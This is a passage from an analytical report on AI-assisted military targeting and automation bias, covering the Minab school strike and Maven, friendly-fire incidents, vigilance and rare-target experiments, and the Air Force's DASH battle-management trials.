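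Investigators still held that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) likewise stresses the failings of crews and commanders. The Navy's short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge the decision, but omits the faulty IFF. Automation played a part because faulty software deprived the crew of the evidence that would have identified the jets. But the published findings describe the captain's decision to fire and do not blame an automatic launch.

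The evidence is much weaker for the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, whose six crew members all survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which many readers might take to mean a ground battery.

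When Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* described the investigation, neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved. In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in saying so (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). If the reports about the Kuwaiti jet are right, a pilot fired the missiles. A faulty display or identification signal could have misled that pilot, but no public finding establishes this, so the case is not evidence about automation either way.

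The same is true for now of an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft but does not explain how the mistake arose (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

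## Checking target lists: Maven and the Minab school strike

Air-defence crews have a minute or less to judge something moving towards them, while people who check target lists deal mostly with buildings and may have years to get an entry right. Even so, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. American records still described the building as part of a military base.

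*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes senior US officials as saying that planners used the Maven Smart System in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) calls it arguably the US military's most significant AI project. Project Maven's engineers first wanted software to search drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the volume of data, the repetitive work and the effects of human fatigue made this an ideal problem for AI.

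### From a building to a target list

In an invented example, an analyst in 2010 sees naval lorries outside a warehouse in satellite images of a port and records the warehouse's coordinates and its function, "naval stores". American forces keep such entries in MIDB, a central database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation.

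Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, can then put the warehouse on its own target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) explains that the US has compiled this list over decades and that military lawyers examine it. The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. If somebody identifies a target as a school, it should come off the target list.

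Before a strike, analysts may check whether the intelligence behind an entry is accurate, a step called target vetting. The Decoder notes that this step is optional. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at each target again. If they notice something odd, they would normally ask for computer vision, software that can compare old and new images pixel by pixel. A commander then decides whether to strike and has a duty to distinguish military from civilian objects.

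Now suppose that a grocer took over the warehouse in 2015. A reviewer who compares the newest image with one from 2010 sees that the lorries have gone and that shoppers' cars fill the yard. Another reviewer only confirms that a large building stands at the recorded coordinates, and finds nothing wrong. Both can truthfully report that they checked the entry. Confirming the coordinates is quick and gives the right answer for every building whose use has stayed the same, so a reviewer can do it for years without learning that it misses changes like this one.

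Comparing images and looking for other evidence takes trained people, and the US military had let their numbers fall. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### The steps Maven shortens

Before Maven, planners copied information between separate programs. Stanley described a "broken workflow" of PowerPoint slides and analysts turning between eight disconnected screens. In a March Palantir video covered by CNN, he said people had been "literally moving detections left and right" across eight or nine systems.

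The data company Palantir builds Maven, which combines this work in one program. Computer vision marks objects in images and video, and a language model such as Anthropic's Claude summarises relevant documents. The system can suggest targets, rank them and calculate the fuel and munitions needed for an attack. Planners then drag and drop the results into a strike plan. Albergotti reports that this condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

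According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Project Maven, more than 179 data feeds flow into the system (GZERO Media, 2026). She says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

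The best-known estimate of the labour saved also uses that invasion for comparison. In a 2024 case study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 in 2003. The comparison covers staff numbers and efficiency, but not how many targets were correct or how many of the 2,000 people had done checks that nobody in the smaller cell does.

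Most of the time saved is in finding objects, collecting documents and writing plans. Albergotti's sources said that the military's AI helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, and much less with fixed sites that are already on a list. If the old warehouse is on the list, Maven can match it with a missile in minutes, but somebody still has to find out about the grocer. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the process leading to those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

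### The morning of 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught children of Revolutionary Guard officers and other local children. It was in the same walled compound as a Guard base, separated from it by a fence. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reconstructs the morning of the strike from video, satellite images and interviews.

Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when staff heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. Staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father picked up his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

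The casualty monitor Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at about 11.16. She said the second came less than a minute later. Other accounts put the attack slightly later, and Iran's education ministry reported three strikes on the school. The Associated Press found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, so the strike on the school was part of a larger attack on the base.

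Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In April, the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Associated Press gives Airwars' full range as 157 to 168. A United Nations mission also arrived at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The best-supported figure is 157, because Airwars checked official names against independent sources.

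Within two weeks of the strike, US officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The government has been less direct in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it, but in July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

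### How the old label survived

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst who labelled the whole compound as military before the fence went up may have been right at the time.

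In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. MARS, an automated replacement for MIDB, was years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

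The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that the building's "target coding" still marked it as military when the DIA passed it to Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and would have shown the fence and the separate entrance. Old imagery alone would then not explain the mistake, because a reviewer still had to notice the change and ask why a naval base would fence off one of its own buildings.

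Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the prompts to re-verify the intelligence appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

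These warnings may have resembled the ones that F-35 squadrons learned to overrule. A warning that intelligence is old does not show that a building has changed use, and most old entries are probably still labelled correctly. The Los Angeles Times found that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same warning, it would have done little to distinguish the school from the rest. If only a few did, a commander could have removed or rechecked those targets with almost no effect on the campaign, and bypassing the warnings is much harder to defend.

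People approved the strikes, so a human was in the loop. But their own records listed the target as military, and the people who knew otherwise had recorded that elsewhere. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also relied on faulty information, but they had about a minute to decide, while American analysts had roughly ten years to record that the building had become a school.

### People, software or both

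Semafor published its account on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike. Albergotti spoke to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed the people who had built the target list over many years, saying they had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Some of this information was easy to find, and Reuters came across the school in Iranian business listings.

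Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare images and search far more sources than people can. That is plausible if operators have set the system up to do so, but it doesn't show that the software planners used that day played no part in the mistake. His sources could not say whether anybody had asked for a computer-vision review.

Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that, according to Bloomberg, investigators named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline overstates AI's role, since overreliance on AI was one of four causes named. EconoTimes also reports that, according to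 Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources explain how a school got on the list, and later reporting supports them on that point, because the label was years older than Maven's use in this war. Bloomberg's sources also explain why nobody removed it. People can create a false entry, software can rank it highly, and a commander who trusts the ranking can approve it. Officials involved in the review probably had better evidence than outsiders, but readers cannot check how they weighed the causes.

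"Overreliance on AI" could also mean several things. Reviewers may have assumed that Maven had already checked whether its suggestions were up to date, which would be automation bias if they also disregarded the prompts to re-verify. Or commanders may have relied on Maven to supply so many targets that the staff had no time to examine each one. In that case, better training would not help reviewers much, and the remedy would be fewer targets or more staff.

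The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to create in 2022, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (The Intercept, 2026). Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. The cuts cannot explain why the entry was wrong in 2019, before the center existed. Bryant also said that while he worked there, people knew the list was out of date. The cuts removed some of the people who might have found the school in time, but nobody has shown that they would have checked the Minab entry before the war.

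| Question | What reporters have learned | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the school on the list? | The New York Times: the DIA's coding marked it as military | Who last reviewed the entry and which images they used |
| What did Maven do? | EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg: it recommended the site | Whether it only ranked an existing entry or added evidence of its own |
| Did anybody test the intelligence? | The Decoder: Central Command reviewed its targets before the war | Whether the optional vetting took place |
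| Did commanders have a warning? | Cohen: they bypassed warnings about old intelligence | How many other targets carried the same warning |

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office. Maven's records of what each reviewer opened, and the interviews with the people who approved the strike, would confirm or refute much of it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which fits the other reports but adds no evidence.

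### An inquiry without a public result

The military normally studies a strike's effects in three stages. Within a week of the Minab attack it had finished the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they considered unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace that stage.

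That general submitted findings in April. According to the official, Central Command then held on to them because the failures went back years and needed further examination. One of Cohen's sources said the command had also "locked down" the interviews. If so, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. Engineers used F-16 pilots' complaints about unwanted pull-ups to improve Auto GCAS. Planners can learn just as much from another planner's mistake on a target list, but only if they hear how it happened.

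Stewart and Ali reported in July that members of Congress had repeatedly asked for the findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Associated Press contrasts the delay with the Pentagon's response to a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, when it accepted responsibility and described its operations in less than a month. The Pentagon had still not published the Minab inquiry in late October, so who is legally accountable for the strike also remains unresolved.

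### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software before publication, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more public information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

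At Minab, a program of this kind might have compared the images from 2013 and 2016 and detected the new fence. It might also have found the school in a business listing and marked the entry as doubtful. An analyst would then have looked at the evidence and asked the DIA to change the label. This is a good use for AI, because searching thousands of entries for signs of change is tedious and software doesn't get tired. It is also safer than having AI recommend strikes, since a wrong recommendation can kill people and a wrong flag only takes up some of an analyst's time.

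Flags have their own weaknesses. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 entries now contain civilians, and that the software flags 18 of them along with 482 correct entries. Analysts who examine all 500 flags will find 18 of the 20 mistakes. But more than 96 per cent of the flags will be false, so analysts in a hurry may start to dismiss them, as commanders reportedly did with the prompts in February. Analysts may also stop checking entries without a flag, including the two mistakes the software missed. An enemy could also exploit the search by posting a fake online listing for a clinic inside a real base.

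Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. An analyst may conclude that a flagged building is a school and drop it from the next day's plan, but unless someone also changes the record, the old label can return when another planner uses the database. The 2019 note failed in much the same way. Connecting the databases would be less novel than adding another AI model, but it would address the best-documented failure in the case.

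Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself, but the department is giving AI a larger part in proposing them. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon unveiled an initiative for AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. A tool from June 2026 uses agents to offer commanders target options "within seconds". That speed is useful against a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away while planners discuss it, but it gains very little against a building that has stood in the same place for a decade. For fixed targets, commanders could have agents search for evidence that a target-list entry is wrong long before anyone needs it.

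The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI helps to make. They were concerned about software that recommends targets as well as weapons that choose their own, because both can shorten the time in which a person could intervene. The Minab strike supports their argument about approval, but it is weaker evidence about time, because the failures to share and record what analysts knew began years before there was any time pressure.

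### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

Supporters of AI targeting say that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. A comparison of many strikes might settle whether they are right, which one bad strike can't do. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt at such a comparison by the journalist Namir Shabibi. He used Manson's reporting that the military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn* that developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

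The study compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
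| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to both increases. If it found more targets, commanders could order more strikes, and civilian deaths could rise even if every strike was as accurate as before.

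However, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. The looser rules alone could explain why there were more strikes and more deaths in each one. They could also hide a benefit, if Maven prevented some deaths that the new rules would otherwise have caused. The figures cover strikes attributed to the United States, and the death counts are minimums, so better reporting in the later period could also account for part of the difference.

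The biggest gap is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so a comparison of two periods mixes strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Shabibi (2026) concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His data support that conclusion. The headline could easily lead a reader to think that Maven increased harm, but the data do not show this.

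Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria where Maven's role is clearer. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was pointed at it. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. He said his friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians and never released the results of a second review.

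If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was the commander's judgement about who was in it. A test of how well the software finds vehicles would have counted this as a success. But without the detection, the commander might never have had to make that judgement, and the men might have survived.

The military may not be able to sort its own strikes in this way. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is accurate, neither the Pentagon nor its critics can show how Maven affects civilian deaths. Recording Maven's part in each new strike would at least let investigators compare strikes made under the same rules.

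## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Experimenters plant errors themselves, so they can count how many of them people catch. The reports on Minab cannot show how often a reviewer notices a wrong entry, because investigators usually learn of an error only after it has done harm. Few researchers have run such experiments with soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe their study of West Point cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

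### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. Then they judged ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the first five of these, the picture was partly obscured but still showed enough to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

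In most rounds, after the cadet gave a first answer, a supposed team member offered advice. This adviser was described as either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and as either having completed extensive testing and training or still going through it. The cadet could then keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomised the kind of adviser, the description of its testing and whether the advice was right. A cadet makes an error of commission if, for example, she correctly calls an aircraft friendly but changes her answer after reading that a well-tested algorithm has identified it as an enemy.

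Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. These civilians had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes that survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

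### Why the regression gives higher figures

Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The advice was wrong in about half the trials. Twenty errors in 258 trials is 7.8 per cent, and 143 in 796 is 18 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also used a regression, a type of statistical model, to compare cadets and civilians on only the trials with wrong advice, holding constant age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Given the sample size, the true figure for cadets could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. These higher figures are the better guide to how often a machine's mistake changes somebody's mind.

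The 20 switches are not the only mistakes that got through, because sometimes a cadet had already chosen the wrong answer when the AI recommended the same one. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, about 59 of the 258 pieces of wrong advice matched an error the cadet had already made. Adding the 20 switches gives 79 wrong final answers, so a human check would have missed roughly three in ten of the AI's mistakes. The AI would have caused only a quarter of those errors, but all of them matter to a commander who relies on the check.

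### The puzzle of the rejected advice

In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

In most of the 229 trials that make up the cadets' 44.4 per cent, the cadets had probably already given the right answer and kept it. The AI gave correct advice in only about 258 trials, so counting all 229 as rejections would mean that cadets turned down good advice almost nine times in ten, which is much less likely. At 77 per cent accuracy, cadets would already have been right in about 199 of the 229, leaving 30 in which a cadet who was wrong refused to be corrected. The study acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust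 of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The two nearly identical percentages are therefore weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

### Why the cadets did better

The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and had used it more, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that education and training made them more careful. Their regression gives this only limited support, because neither background in AI nor practice scores had a significant effect on errors once it controlled for membership of the West Point group. Military training in decision-making may explain the difference, but so may motivation, since the course director emailed 529 cadets offering a small bonus on their course mark and fewer than half completed the survey. The surveys were also three years apart, and people's readiness to doubt an AI may well have changed since 2022.

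In their full sample of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that background in AI was linked to how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those with the least background did so about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. However, the percentages include sensible changes after correct advice, so they measure the AI's influence rather than the rate of error. Few people were near the top of the scale of AI background, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

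The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as untested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The civilians hardly distinguished between well-tested and untested advisers. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would help the cadets in a headquarters where testing predicts accuracy, but it could not help in the experiment, because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one.

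The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong about half the time. Someone checking a target list may see hundreds of correct entries before a wrong one, so the study is weak evidence of how people perform on the five-hundredth check of a shift. It also could not measure errors of omission, because the cadets always had an aircraft in front of them and a question to answer, while a radar operator often has neither.

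### Two hours at Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test that isolated the most monotonous part of the job and published the results in 1948. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, or once in 150 movements on average, the pointer jumped a double step at an irregular interval, and the participant had to press a key.

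In the first half-hour, watchers missed about one double jump in six. In each later half-hour they missed more than one in four. Most of the vigilance decrement therefore came early, which is the source of Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour. Mackworth also found that people kept up their early performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they were told after each signal whether they had caught it. Real operators rarely get such feedback, because when they miss a submarine, usually nobody else has noticed it either.

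Later researchers have found the decline in many other tasks, but its size varies with the task and researchers still dispute its cause. In a 2016 paper in *Psychological Review*, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that the usual statistics can make watchers seem worse at telling signals from everything else when they have only become less willing to report a signal. An army would need to know which is happening, because rest might restore a tired operator's perception, but an operator who has stopped expecting signals may need a reminder that they do occur.

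Mackworth's figures do not apply directly to a ship or a Patriot control station. His watchers sat alone and nothing depended on their answers, while a crew can talk and share the watch, and has reason to fear the consequences of a miss. But a crew may wait days for a signal, while Mackworth's watchers had one every two or three minutes on average.

### Targets that almost never appear

People can miss rare things even when they are not tired. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2005. Their volunteers searched pictures of objects against a noisy background and said whether a tool was among them. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

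The volunteers had learned that most pictures were empty, so they stopped searching sooner. This saves time and nearly always gives the right answer. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe's group concluded that people were demanding more evidence before they reported a target, rather than losing the ability to see it.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged the finding in 2007. They suspected that volunteers who had pressed "no" hundreds of times sometimes pressed it again by reflex and noticed the target a moment too late. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then tried the same option with harder pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage, and people still missed many rare targets. A correction button is easy to add and worth having, but it helps only people who have seen the target.

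The best evidence from real work comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as one set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The radiologists were experts and the stakes were real, so inexperience or boredom with a laboratory task cannot explain the gap.

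If one entry in a thousand on a target list were wrong, errors would be ten times rarer than the rarest tools in the 2005 experiment. The experiment's picture searches most closely resemble the work of an analyst who looks through satellite images for signs that a building has changed use. They are less like reading a written recommendation, where the mistake may be a missing fact that closer reading would not reveal. Wolfe's group found that people doing search tasks missed fewer rare items after short bursts of practice in which the items appeared often and they received full feedback, though this only partly solved the problem. A headquarters could do something similar by planting errors in a target list, provided that it removed them before anyone acted on the list.

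### Reliable software gets fewer checks

Reliable machines rarely make mistakes, and people tend to miss mistakes that are rare. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) cited by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people consistently made more automation bias errors when the automation was steadily accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the missed faults when the software's reliability alternated between high and low, but about a third when it stayed constant. Armies would not make their software worse to keep people attentive, but they could vary the work, for instance by having an analyst judge some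 entries before seeing what the software recommends.

Parasuraman's volunteers did several tasks at once, and many specialists had thought that overreliance was mainly a problem for busy people. Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too, usually when people had to diagnose something and checking the machine's answer was complicated. Target review fits that description better than a radar watch does. Lyell and Coiera also warn that the literature is fragmented and that few studies tested automation bias against a control group, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

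*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured errors of omission, which the West Point study could not. Participants used software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. They missed errors when the software gave no alert, and they acted on alerts that were wrong. Correct alerts sharply reduced mistakes, so turning the software off would also have done harm. Interruptions and harder tasks did not affect automation bias, contrary to what the researchers expected.

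Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants with software to help them spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information they needed to check a prescription. When the software was wrong, those who had checked less made more errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that measures such as telling people to check more have had little success so far.

Two clinical papers describe when people are most likely to let a machine's error through. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists working with a system that has generally been reliable, handling several tasks at once and nearing the end of a shift. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds ambiguous or rare cases, time pressure and screens that make acceptance the default. All of these conditions could apply to a military planner at three in the morning on the first day of a war. A headquarters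 can shorten shifts and require reviewers to record the evidence for an approval, though it cannot prevent rare cases.

### Plans in seconds: the DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on work closer to that of a wartime headquarters. Its trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), gave software teams two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the second trial, the tools matched weapons to targets (U.S. Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025). The third trial set broader problems, such as moving aircraft to another base (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026). A trial in May 2026 linked three tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

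| Trial | People without AI | AI tools' own output | People working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Baseline for comparison | No separate figure | About seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2, July–August 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; error rates similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid | No share of workable plans given |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool | No share of workable plans given |
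| Linked tools, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | No separate figure | Five or six taskings in the same time, in one team's account |

The figures for the first trial and the timings for the second come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which calculates that the AI was 400 times faster per plan in the second trial. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a speed-up of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Either way, software writes plans much faster than people can check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of each 300 were not. At ten seconds a plan, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to skim the options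 for one problem.

The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could read the top few and skip the rest. Human review then depends on whether the manager can spot the flaw in a highly ranked plan. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the errors in the second trial were subtle. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he gave the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) reports that some tools made such mistakes because the Air Force had given them no weather data. An experienced battle manager considers the weather automatically and has a good chance of catching this mistake.

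That advantage disappears when the battle manager does not know the subject. The second trial included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the AI because it suggested options he would not have considered, but those are also the options he is least able to check.

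The third trial produced the most striking comparison, 97 per cent against 48. Ohlund qualified this result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under stress, while the company behind the best tool had reworked all of it so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit could carry out.

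So 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how well a trained staff plans its usual work, and 97 per cent is the best result rather than a typical one. The comparison is still strong evidence that good software can beat tired people at unfamiliar planning problems, so anyone arguing for human approval cannot assume that the human would have written the better plan.

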